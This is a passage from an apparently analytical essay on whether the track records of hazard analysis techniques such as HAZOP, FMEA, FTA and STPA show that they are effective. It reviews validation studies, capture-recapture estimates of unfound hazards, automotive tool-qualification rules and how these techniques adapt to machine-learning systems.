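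Until January 2013, anyone compiling a track record for FTA and FMEA would have counted this analysis as a success, because it was complete and two organizations had reviewed it. GS Yuasa also had more than 14,000 cells of similar design in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably. That record also contributed to the false confidence, and Rae and Alexander think it helps explain why the company did so few physical tests.

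The accident investigators criticized unjustified assumptions and the reviewers who missed them. These criticisms may well be fair, but they concern how people used FTA and FMEA. Rae and colleagues observe that defenders of QRA often blame its problems on misuse. But if assessors credit a technique with every success and blame its users for every failure, the technique's record can only improve. An assessor who excludes failures by incompetent teams should also exclude those teams' accident-free projects.

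Rae and Alexander define probative blindness as a property of a particular activity, done by particular people at a particular time, so an FMEA can be informative on one project and probatively blind on the next. Rae and Alexander identified their cases with hindsight, from four major accidents, and present their explanations as hypotheses. The cases therefore don't establish how common the problem is, but they show that a count of completed analyses can include some that had no chance of finding the hazard that mattered.

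### Is it the same technique each time?

A component's record belongs to one version of it, but a technique is harder to define because each analysis depends on the team, its information and the customs of its industry. Rae and colleagues review exercises in which several teams used the same source data about the same industrial plants to estimate the likelihood of civilian deaths from a gas release. Their estimates commonly differed by more than a factor of a thousand, and in some cases by a factor of a million. The teams could choose their own quantitative risk assessment (QRA) methods, so the differences don't come only from applying the same method differently. The exercises also compared estimates of likelihood, not lists of hazards. Still, "an experienced team did a QRA" evidently covers very different kinds of work.

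Guidance documents and academic papers can't show how engineers assess risk in practice. For *Risk Assessment in the Wild* (2012), Rae and Hawkins collected real risk assessments through public searches, freedom of information requests and private requests. The assessments varied in field, purpose and format. Rae and Hawkins warn that their collection is too arbitrary to show how common any practice is, but its variety is still a reason to ask what the teams behind a track record did, not just which technique they named.

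Researchers also modify techniques. The 2023 paper on self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running, adds a step to STPA for classifying those changes. It argues that the new version should be at least as effective as the original because it keeps all the original steps, but concedes that this depends on the answer to "are we still doing STPA?" Under the rules for components, the new version would count as a different item. That seems too strict for a technique, since an extra step will usually add hazards to the list without removing any. However, the extra work could leave a team with less time and attention for the original steps, so although it is reasonable to expect the new version to be at least as effective, it still needs to be tested.

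### What long use does show

A long record of use is good evidence that a technique is practical, because many people have learned it, applied it with ordinary budgets and produced results that others could use. Rae and colleagues find that people use real risk assessments for many purposes, including choosing between designs, finding improvements and tracking risk over time. They believe that QRA, done well, probably helps people design safer systems even if its numbers are wrong. It may do this, for example, by helping specialists from different fields communicate or by showing where more research is needed. They add that nobody has properly tested whether it makes systems safer than cheaper, non-quantitative methods do.

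Experience also shows how a technique goes wrong. Rae and colleagues drew on standards, academic papers, published peer reviews and their own work to compile a catalogue of flaws in QRA, ranked by how badly they undermine an assessment. They call the ranking a hypothesis that still needs evaluation. Nobody could compile such a catalogue for a technique that only its inventors had used. An assessor can use it to check whether a team ignored maintenance and start-up, left out human error, wrongly assumed that failures were independent, or obtained a result that matches the official risk target suspiciously well.

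Accidents are the most informative part of a track record. Under the assumptions of the calculation above, a project is about 4.5 times as likely to have an accident from a missed hazard with the poor technique as with the good one. One such accident therefore offsets the evidence from about 107 accident-free projects. A thorough investigation can also reveal why the analysts missed the hazard, and later teams can add that hazard to their prompts. For example, anyone who analyses a blowout preventer now has good reason to ask what happens if the pipe buckles.

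This kind of correction requires people to change what they do. Rae and colleagues say that empirical studies do not seem to have influenced how practitioners conduct QRA. The Columbia investigators found that NASA's renewed faith in revised procedures had undermined the cultural improvements that followed the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. A developer who cites a technique's history would therefore make a better case by identifying known failures and the changes that followed than by counting years of use.

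### How software tools earn confidence from use

The car industry has rules for a closely related problem, which is how to gain confidence in the software tools that engineers use to develop safety-related systems. Examples include code generators and programs that check code for errors. These tools are not part of the car, but their mistakes can make it unsafe. Part 8 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) treats confidence in software tools and the proven-in-use argument for components as separate processes.

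ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electrical industry association, explains how developers decide how much confidence a tool needs. They first ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If it could, they ask how likely other development steps are to prevent or catch the error. The answers determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3, and a tool at level 1 needs no qualification. A code generator can be at level 1 if engineers fully verify the code it produces. A program that checks code for a particular type of error is at level 3 if no other test looks for that type.

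For tools at levels 2 and 3, developers can use "increased confidence from use". According to Iskande's *ISO 26262 Essentials*, they must show that people have already used the tool for the same purpose, with similar use cases, operating environments and functional constraints. Developers can instead evaluate the supplier's process for developing the tool, validate the tool by testing, or show that the supplier developed it to a safety standard.

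How far the standard recommends each method depends on the risk. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A, the least demanding, to ASIL D. A table from TASKING, a supplier of software development tools, gives the recommendations:

| Method | ASIL A and B, and ASIL C at tool level 2 | ASIL C at tool level 3, and ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
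| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | Recommended | Highly recommended |

These rules don't apply to hazard analysis techniques, but a technique is most like the code checker at level 3. It typically fails by overlooking a hazard, and later requirements and tests are mostly based on the hazards it did find. By analogy, a record of use would be reasonable support for a technique on a low-risk system, but on a high-risk system it should carry less weight than a test.

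The analogy makes techniques look easier to justify than they are. Users of a code checker can run the same numbered version on the same code again and compare the results, whereas a HAZOP depends on the knowledge and imagination of a new team each time. Qualifying the software that supports an analysis doesn't solve this problem. Iskande mentions a qualification kit for Medini Analyze, a safety analysis program. Such a kit can help show that the program processes an FMEA correctly, but not that the analysts entered all the failure modes that matter.

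The aviation standard DO-330 sets out when a developer can rely on a tool's earlier qualification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) summarizes its rules. A developer may reuse a qualified tool without requalifying it if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the developer must show that the new one is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply. If the tool itself has changed, the developer must work out which parts of the earlier qualification still hold and renew the rest. All three rules apply to tools that have already been qualified, whereas an analysis technique's record of use may include no comparable test.

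One way to validate a software tool is to run test cases with known answers. The equivalent for HAZOP would be to give a team a system whose hazards other people have already established and count how many the team finds.

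## How many hazards do established techniques find when someone measures?

Researchers who lack a complete list of a real system's hazards have to test a technique by comparing its results with a substitute, and the score depends on which substitute they choose. Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, used three substitutes to test HAZOP and work safety analysis, a technique for finding hazards in people's jobs. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) proposed the resulting measures for wider use. It noted that critics often called safety analyses incomplete, but that too little scientific evaluation had been done to give the criticism a sound basis.

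### Reliability, coverage and validity

To measure reliability, several analysts or teams apply the technique to the same system without conferring, and the researcher pools their lists. To measure coverage, the researcher adds what other techniques found, but leaves out anything the technique isn't meant to find. Validity compares the analysis with reports of actual accidents. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, give the measures as ratios:

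reliability = hazards found by one analyst or team / all hazards found in the experiment

coverage = hazards found with the technique / all hazards found in the experiment that the technique is meant to find

validity = hazards in accident reports that the technique also found / all hazards in accident reports

Suppose two teams apply HAZOP to the hospital's image classifier and list 12 and 14 hazards, with 8 in common. Together they list 18 different hazards, so the first team's reliability is 67 per cent and the second's is 78 per cent. An FMEA and an STPA then reveal several more hazards, but HAZOP's guide words should have prompted only two of them, so HAZOP's coverage is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. After some years in service, incident reports describe 10 hazards, of which the HAZOP teams had listed 6, so HAZOP's validity is 60 per cent.

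Validity is closest to what a safety case needs, because the other two measures leave out any hazard that every analyst missed. Coverage also leaves out hazards outside a technique's scope, although those hazards can still hurt patients. But validity can't be measured until there are accident reports, which Caseley and colleagues warn may be incomplete even after a system is retired.

According to Caseley and colleagues, Suokas measured 89 per cent coverage and 71 per cent validity for HAZOP. Reliability reached 100 per cent in only one of three studies. It fell as low as 50 per cent when he also counted events that could lead to an accident and standing conditions that made one more likely. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards, and in another the analysis missed more than 40 per cent of one subsystem's hazards.

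Suokas traced many of the omissions to the search procedures, which he thought were more like rules of thumb than algorithms. Two competent teams can therefore follow HAZOP correctly and produce different lists of hazards.

### What four techniques would have found in real incidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, measured validity on a larger scale. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They considered four techniques: HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which looks for mistakes in operators' actions), and the management oversight and risk tree (which also covers failures of management).

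The overall validity was 0.55, so the evaluators expected the techniques to identify little more than half of the factors that had contributed to the incidents. Validity was 0.66 for physical factors, 0.49 for human factors, and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The evaluators expected the techniques to cover management and information mainly in general terms, and to identify the specific problem behind an incident less often.

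The evaluators read each description and decided which contributors a plant-wide analysis would have identified, but no team carried out these analyses. The evaluators already knew what had gone wrong, and people tend to overestimate how easily they would have foreseen something they know happened, so 0.55 could be too high. The choice of incidents could also make it too low. If a plant's engineers have already found and controlled the obvious hazards, incidents will tend to come from the less obvious ones, and any technique will do worse on those than on the plant's hazards as a whole.

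It is hard to say which bias is larger, so 0.55 is a rough figure. The differences between the three kinds of factor are probably more reliable, because both biases affect all three. Suokas and Pyy recommended adding detailed analyses of important human activities, developing new methods for misdiagnosis, and systematically collecting operating experience to supplement the analysis done during design.

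### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, doesn't need accident reports. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. If the two catches are independent and every animal is equally easy to catch, the proportion of tagged animals in the second catch should be about the same as in the whole population.

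For hazards, one team's list supplies the tags and the other team's list is the second catch. Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the numbers of hazards on the two lists, *N*₁₂ the number on both, and *N* the unknown total. The proportion of the second list that the first team also found should be close to the proportion of all hazards that the first team found:

*N*₁₂/*N*₂ ≈ *N*₁/*N*, so *N* ≈ *N*₁*N*₂/*N*₁₂

The first team's detection rate, *N*₁/*N*, is therefore about *N*₁₂/*N*₂. For the two HAZOP teams that found 12 and 14 hazards, with 8 in common, the estimated total would be 21. They found 18 between them, so about three hazards remain unfound, and their detection rates are about 57 and 67 per cent.

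Caseley and colleagues applied this method to a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence had paid two competing contractors to develop proposals for the same equipment, which was to be fitted to a mobile land platform. Both contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification, and the other spent 350. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase. A different auditor, who did not see the earlier results, compared them again at the end.

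| | Midpoint, including optional enhancements | Midpoint, without enhancements | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated detection rates | 48–55% | 49–67% | 85–88% |

The customer later abandoned the enhancements, so comparing the second and third columns is fairer. The estimated number of hazards that both contractors had missed fell from 11 or 12 at the midpoint to about one by the end.

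Caseley and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from the hazard identification process maturing. That is plausible, but the two auditors had to decide which entries described the same hazard, and they may have used different standards. For example, "Exposure to excessive noise" and "High audible noise level" look like a match, although the second could mean that noise reveals a military position to an enemy. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7 hazards and the detection rates about 73 and 75 per cent.

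Some hazards were unmatched because the contractors had proposed different designs. Others were probably omissions, such as excessive vibration, which only one contractor listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the other listed. The ministry told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions, which was useful whatever the true detection rate was.

The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards that both had identified. They differed by one grade on seven, by two grades on three, and by three grades on two. In those last two cases, one contractor called the hazard negligible and the other called it catastrophic. Most of the differences that the investigators examined had a reasonable explanation. For example, one design used more toxic materials.

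The 85 to 88 per cent is a result for two experienced teams using several methods at the end of a project phase, not a detection rate for HAZOP alone. Caseley and colleagues cite other work to support their view that finding 85 or 86 per cent of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result, but they present only this case in detail.

### When both teams have the same blind spot

The formula assumes that one team's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the other team found it. Caseley and colleagues warn that the estimate is biased if some hazards are easier to find than others. This bias is likely when both teams use the same technique, because the same prompts direct them to the same hazards.

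Suppose the defence equipment had 20 more hazards that neither contractor's methods could have found. The two logs would have been the same, with 40 and 41 hazards and 35 in common, so the estimate would still have been about 47. But the true total would have been about 67, and each contractor would have found about 60 per cent of the hazards instead of more than 85 per cent.

The hazards don't have to be impossible to find. Suppose a system has 60 hazards, and each team has a 95 per cent chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 20 per cent chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. Each team finds 34.5 on average:

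30 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.2 = 34.5

The expected overlap is about 28.3:

30 × 0.95² + 30 × 0.2² ≈ 28.3

The estimated total is 34.5²/28.3, or about 42. By that estimate, each team found 82 per cent of the hazards, but the actual figure is 57.5 per cent. The estimate misses most of the hard-to-find hazards because they rarely appear on either list.

Teams with different strengths can cause the opposite error. Suppose half of the 60 hazards are clinical and half concern software. A team of clinicians finds 90 per cent of the clinical hazards and 30 per cent of the software hazards, and a team of software engineers does the reverse. Each team finds 36 hazards, with about 16 in common, so the estimated total is about 80, which is 20 too high. But together the teams have found about 56 hazards, far more than either found alone.

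A low estimated detection rate is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a high rate is of safety, as long as the auditor has matched the lists properly. Two HAZOP teams that agree closely have shown that other people can repeat their analysis. But to learn whether HAZOP itself misses certain kinds of hazard, an assessor needs a list from another source, such as incident reports or a different technique.

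### Comparing STPA with older techniques

Many comparisons of techniques involve STPA, because its supporters argue that it finds hazards that FMEA and FTA miss. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, tested this claim with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The pairings differed between groups so that each technique was applied once to each system. The students received two hours of training in each technique, then spent up to two hours applying it.

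Each group combined its members' results into one list of software safety requirements, which state what the software must or must not do to avoid causing harm. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured recall, meaning the share of all reported requirements that came from a technique. They also measured the share of requirement types, such as those dealing with missing inputs or wrong outputs, that the technique addressed. They called this coverage, but it differs from Suokas's measure.

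| Technique | Mean recall | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 0.231 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant for every pair of techniques, and STPA took significantly longer than the other two. The STPA groups still produced about 10 per cent more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use.

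The three mean recall scores add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the total was the three lists added together without removing duplicates. Equally productive techniques would each have scored 0.333, so STPA's recall of 0.443 does not mean that it missed 56 per cent of the requirements. The experiment supports a claim that STPA produced nearly twice as many requirements as FTA, but it can't show what share of the necessary requirements any technique found.

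The evidence for a difference is also weaker than it would be with 21 independent results, because the effectiveness scores came from nine group lists, three for each technique. The students had little experience of safety analysis, and FTA isn't well suited to a test of how many different requirements people produce, because FTA needs a top event to start from. The scheme for classifying requirements came partly from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. This may have favoured STPA on the share of types, though it wouldn't affect the recall figures.

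A comparison on another collision-avoidance system, for cars, had a different result. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues had one analyst apply STPA and another apply FMEA to the same system description. The FMEA analyst did not see the STPA results. Neither analyst had a time limit, and they took about equally long. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with 13 in common and 30 distinct hazards in all. Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the techniques gave similar results.

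The two analysts found similar numbers of hazards, but each missed eight or nine that the other found. A capture-recapture estimate from these figures would give a total of about 36 hazards, of which each analyst found roughly 60 per cent. One analyst per technique is too few to show whether the differences came from the technique or the person. The STPA analyst made the initial comparison of the lists, and the FMEA analyst reviewed it.

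Sulaman and colleagues observe that many earlier comparisons favouring STPA involved people who had helped develop it. In one comparison they describe, STPA of a procedure for changing aircraft altitude over oceans identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official analyses. This is good evidence that the official analyses were incomplete, but weaker evidence that STPA is better overall, because a new analysis of almost any complex system is likely to add something, and the later analysts could build on what others had learned. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a review of techniques for control systems in nuclear plants, likewise found the early experience with STPA very positive but wanted more independent evidence.

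Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues compared four techniques in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*. They held three one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry, on automated haul trucks, automated underground mining and remotely operated processing plants. The participants used a general hazard identification method, STPA, a version of FMEA, and SAfER, which considers the different strategies people might use in a situation. They thought the general method was the most useful for identifying threats, while SAfER had the highest overall rating for effectiveness. Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single technique was effective alone across the three cases.

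These results rest largely on participants' opinions, and the order of the techniques could have influenced the results. In the workshop plan, the general method came first and STPA last, with about 75 minutes for each technique. By the time the participants reached STPA, they had discussed the same system for most of a day, so they had more ideas to draw on but were probably more tired.

Which technique does better also depends on the type of hazard. Sulaman and colleagues describe an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre in which FMEA did better on failures of a system's internal workings, while a technique based on descriptions of how people might misuse the system did better on failures involving users. Knowing which kinds of hazard each technique tends to miss would be more useful to a developer than knowing which technique is best overall.

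### Why the number of hazards is a poor score

The number of hazards on a list depends partly on how finely a team divides them. One defence contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals as separate hazards, while the other wrote "human error". The longer list is more useful because it suggests specific controls, but the first contractor didn't necessarily know of three times as many dangers. In the car study, some STPA hazards each corresponded to two FMEA hazards because the STPA analyst had described them more abstractly.

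A count also gives every hazard the same weight. Suppose a system has ten hazards, one of which accounts for half of the expected harm. A team that misses only that hazard scores 90 per cent by count, but its list covers only half of the harm. Suokas partly dealt with this by considering how many remedial measures the missing findings would have led to, and how many accidents and days of absence were associated with them. These weights are better than a plain count for common workplace injuries, but would be less helpful for a rare disaster that has not happened yet.

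Long lists can also contain hazards that are not credible. Sulaman and colleagues therefore define an effective technique as one that identifies many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones. But someone has to decide which hazards are irrelevant. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, compared participants' predictions with a reference list. Experts examined the predictions that had counted as false alarms because they were not on the list, and judged that some might be credible risks.

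Dallat and Salmon also found that individual participants did poorly, but that validity improved significantly when they pooled the results. Pooling may help because different people find different hazards. If three people each independently find 40 per cent of the hazards, together they should find about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). The benefit is smaller when everyone misses the same hazards. If everyone misses the same third, and each person independently finds 60 per cent of the rest, individuals still find 40 per cent, but three people together find only about 62 per cent. Adding more people who use the same technique in the same way would not raise the total above 67 per cent.

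### How often researchers test techniques

Few of these experiments have been repeated, and there are few studies considering that engineers have used these techniques for decades. About twenty years after Suokas introduced his measures, Caseley and colleagues found no further published evidence that industry had used them. For the mining project, Hassall and colleagues screened more than 600 papers on hazard analysis and risk assessment and kept 20. They described the research comparing the effectiveness of techniques as lean, even though their search went well beyond mining.

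*The state of practice in system safety research evaluation* (Rae, Nicholson and Alexander, 2010) classified two years of papers from a major system safety conference. A small group reported observations of how things worked and evaluated their findings well. A much larger group offered guidance, such as new methods, that nobody had evaluated. Most of these papers did not give enough information for someone else to evaluate the guidance later. This is a serious problem for anyone citing a technique's publication history as evidence, because a hundred papers that each demonstrate the technique on an example may contain no test that it could have failed.

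Later work suggests that the problem has continued. *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis* examined 151 articles published in the journal *Safety Science* between 2010 and 2019. It found no relationship between how often researchers tried to validate their models and the industry, country, type of model or stage of the system's life. Developers therefore have no obvious reason to assume that one industry's techniques are better supported by evidence than another's. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argued that the whole field was stagnating for lack of empirical progress.

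Alexander (2023), in *Exemplar papers for Reality-Based Safety Engineering*, tried to collect good research for others to imitate. He found such work in safety engineering "thin on the ground" and often had to use papers from other fields, whereas papers proposing new methods were plentiful. He distinguishes between illustrating a method with a small example, validating it on a realistic case in a research setting, and evaluating how well it works in practice. By these definitions, the student experiment and the car study are validations. The defence study comes closer to an evaluation, since the contractors were doing real work for a real customer, but it measured their whole process.

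Sadeghi found in *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* that researchers do not commonly validate hazard analyses and that practitioners lack clear guidance on how to do it. She proposed 15 tests of whether an STPA is comprehensive, accurate and credible, and interviewed STPA experts about them. The experts liked having systematic guidance for each step, but Sadeghi acknowledges that the tests still need to be tried in practice.

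## How much of a technique's track record carries over to machine learning?

Most measurements of HAZOP, FMEA and STPA come from process plants, defence equipment and conventional control software. A developer who cites that experience in the safety case for a neural network assumes that the conditions of use are comparable. These conditions, which for a component are its inputs and surroundings, are for a technique the kinds of system that teams have analysed with it. The assumption holds if a competent team following the same steps would miss no more problems in a machine-learning system than in the older ones. Several features of machine learning give reason to doubt this, and they affect different steps of the analysis.

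### Where machine learning disturbs the analysis

Dong and colleagues explain that HAZOP is based on the theory that harm comes from deviations from design or operating intentions. Engineers can apply the guide word "less" to a coolant pipe because the drawings give the intended flow. They seldom have such a detailed statement of intent for a machine-learning component. Burton (2022) points out in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can specify the correct output for every input except in trivial applications, so training data replaces a detailed specification. Even "detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, or how many misses in a row are tolerable.

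This makes it harder for a HAZOP team to apply guide words to a stated intention. For the hospital's image classifier, the team can say that patients who need treatment should get the output Treatment, but not which patterns of pixels should lead to it. The team can instead compare the output with the real world. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, interpret the guide word "less" for a perception component as detecting fewer objects than are present. This helps the team describe the error, but doesn't show where in the design to look for the cause.

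Machine learning can also cause harm when nothing is broken. Burton attributes wrong outputs to insufficiencies in the trained model that certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a driverless shuttle whose cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so that it may drive too close to the footpath. Such cases complicate the first step of FMEA, which is to list the ways each part can fail. An analyst can enter "misjudges distance to footpath" as a failure mode, but that mostly restates the effect. Burton keeps FMEA's form but treats types of insufficiency as the failure modes, with causes such as missing training data. In FTA, it is hard to assign probabilities to basic events, because a model that does well on most inputs and badly on a few has no single failure probability that suits every situation.

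It is harder to decide what to analyse when a system's behaviour depends on training data. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) observes that a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Analysts usually take HAZOP's nodes (the items to which they apply guide words), FMEA's parts and STPA's control structure from a description of the operating system. That description may leave out the people who labelled the training images. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues found this gap when they analysed an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to locate a dock (*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2022). Their workflow diagram had no labelling step, although inaccurate labels could make the vehicle's object detection less accurate.

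Shared training data can also undermine the independence that FTA often assumes when it combines causes with an AND gate. *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025), a presentation from the science division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows the problem with a related technique, layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. In its example, a driverless factory vehicle makes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. An anomaly detector, a remote operator and an emergency stop each fail one time in ten, and a separate collision-avoidance system fails one time in a hundred. Multiplying these figures gives one collision in a million years, which meets the target of one in 100,000 years.

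Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the navigation system if engineers trained both on similar data. If the detector always failed when the navigation system did, the calculated rate would be ten times higher and would only just meet the target. If a common weakness also raised the collision-avoidance system's failure probability to one in ten, the rate would be ten times the target. The analysts could not detect either problem from the multiplication alone.

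Changes in the environment affect FMEA's scoring step. Chambers scores the vehicle's misreading of its surroundings in unfamiliar lighting at 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for difficulty of detection, for a risk priority number of 315. If new skylights in the factory raised the occurrence score to 8, the number would rise to 504 without any change to the vehicle. HAZOP and STPA have the same problem at the start, when the team decides which surroundings to consider. Hawkins and colleagues note that conventional systems often rely on a human operator to handle unusual situations. Without an operator, analysts have to consider those situations more systematically.

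Frequent model changes make it hard to know when an analysis is out of date. After someone replaces a valve, a HAZOP team can find the rows of its table that mention the valve. But Bloomfield and colleagues warn in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that engineers may be able to trace a requirement only to an entire neural network or a broad set of training data. Retraining could therefore affect every row that involves the network. In STPA, the control structure may stay the same after retraining, but the analysts would have to reconsider the scenarios in which the network causes an unsafe control action.

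### The dilemma of adaptation

HAZOP's track record applies to the method in its existing form, which may not prompt a team to think about mislabelled images. New guide words may prompt the right questions, but they would make it a new version without a track record. Qi and colleagues describe HAZOP as widely and successfully applied for 50 years, yet call the existing guide words "unproven for use in ML applications". They expect most of the words to remain useful but to miss some deviations.

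HAZOP's history makes the dilemma less severe. Researchers at the University of York recount that it began with flows of material through chemical plants and later spread to fields such as the car industry, where teams often apply it to functions. Qi and colleagues mention variants for computer-based systems from 1991 and for programmable electronic systems from 1993. The 50-year record therefore belongs to a family of adapted techniques. If every adaptation cancelled the record, a HAZOP of an insulin pump's software could not rely on the chemical industry's experience either. This history shows that people can adapt HAZOP and find the result practical. It is much weaker evidence that each version found enough hazards, since projects without accidents reveal little about what their analysts missed.

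How much of the record carries over also depends on how the technique is changed. Chambers adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". As with an extra step in STPA, the technique should still find most of what the old prompts would have found. Qi and colleagues instead redefine some words for the development of the model. "Less", which used to mean too little water or additive, now means a smaller amount of data. The redefined word is a new prompt, so experience with the old meaning is not much of a guide to how well it works.

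*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes a 90-minute exercise in which decision-makers look for unrecorded defeaters using the guide words "no/partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". Only "no/partial" closely resembles HAZOP's usual guide words, but the exercise keeps the general method of working through something with a fixed list of prompts. HAZOP's record offers some support for that method but hardly any for this list.

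Molloy (2022) proposes another adaptation, for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and robots. Each new version divides the available experience further, because a project that uses one set of guide words does not directly test the others. Developers also cannot assume that an adaptation is sound just because earlier ones were. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic method for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of the people adapting them.

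### How much researchers expect to carry over

Chambers argues that HAZOP and FMECA (FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is) suit conventional, deterministic systems but miss risks specific to AI. Chambers's examples are algorithmic uncertainty, dependence on training data, deliberate attacks on the model's inputs, and concept drift, in which changing conditions make what the model learned less accurate. These are Chambers's own conclusions and not necessarily the regulator's policy.

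The presentation illustrates the new guide words on the factory vehicle but doesn't compare the results with those of a team using the old ones, so it can't show how much an unmodified HAZOP would have missed. A team could have found one of its hazards, the vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space, with the standard guide words "other than", which Hawkins and colleagues interpret as classifying an object as something it is not. A gradual decline in performance seems easier to overlook without a prompt such as "drift". Chambers concludes that engineers can adapt the traditional methods to simple AI-based systems as an initial step. The argument is against using the old techniques unchanged, and it leaves much of their procedure in place.

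Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, that developers of AI systems cannot feasibly list all the hazards before operation. Classical safety cases assume that engineers design a system to a precise specification and can then identify its hazards with techniques such as FTA and FMEA. But developers of generative AI discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. Some unexpected behaviour, such as the response to a prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material the model is processing), appears only in tests that resemble deployment.

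Suokas and Pyy's study showed that lists for process plants were incomplete too, so the objection is stronger as a claim about where analysts can start. They can normally say what a chemical plant is able to do before they ask how it could go wrong, but a general-purpose model's abilities are partly unknown. This matters much less for the hospital's classifier, which has three fixed outputs.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says it is currently unclear which hazardous events analysts should identify for the most capable general-purpose models. It gives the example of goal misspecification, in which developers train a system towards an objective that differs from what they want. This is an established hazard, but the paper raises the question of whether it counts as one in every system or only in a superintelligent system that is intentionally scheming. No technique can settle that question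 for its users. STPA, for example, requires them to define the losses and hazards in its first step.

Bloomfield and colleagues are more optimistic about finding causes. They write that fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and FRAM (which examines how normal variations in a system's functions combine) "would be applicable to an autonomous system, and to ML". They add that analysts need expertise in the particular type of machine learning, that more dynamic methods might be necessary, and that the likelihood of failure may be hard to assess. This is an expert judgement about whether people can apply the techniques, which is a lower standard than whether the techniques are adequate. A team can fill in a HAZOP table for a neural network and still miss most of the causes that matter.

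Other researchers at York take a similar view. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* says that standard techniques, such as structured brainstorms and checklists, will often apply to robots and autonomous systems, particularly in closed environments where the system replaces a human in well-understood tasks. Open environments and novel behaviour require more guidance.

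This distinction makes sense, but part of what carries over in the easier case is knowledge of the task. Doctors know what happens when someone misses a disease or files a result under the wrong name, and they would bring that knowledge to any technique. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is also more cautious about the next stage of the analysis. Its companion page, *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, accepts HAZOP but says teams may need additional guide words, as well as simulation to explore the system's behaviour fully.

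Supporters of STPA can argue that it needs little change because its main concepts do not depend on the technology. A controller can act too late whether it is a person, a relay or a neural network. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) describes STPA as modelling control and feedback across the whole sociotechnical system. *RL-STPA* (2026) presents this perspective as particularly relevant to reinforcement learning because behaviour learned from rewards and penalties can be hard to anticipate.

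The same researchers nevertheless modify the technique. *RL-STPA* says STPA's steps map clearly to engineered components, but analysts must reinterpret them for a trained control policy. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey, explains why. When a conventional component fails in operation, engineers can normally identify the root cause from how it failed, because they understand its specification and implementation. Existing STPA studies of learning systems tended to analyse the learned component only as a whole. The survey therefore proposes DeepSTPA, which also covers the model's characteristics and development process.

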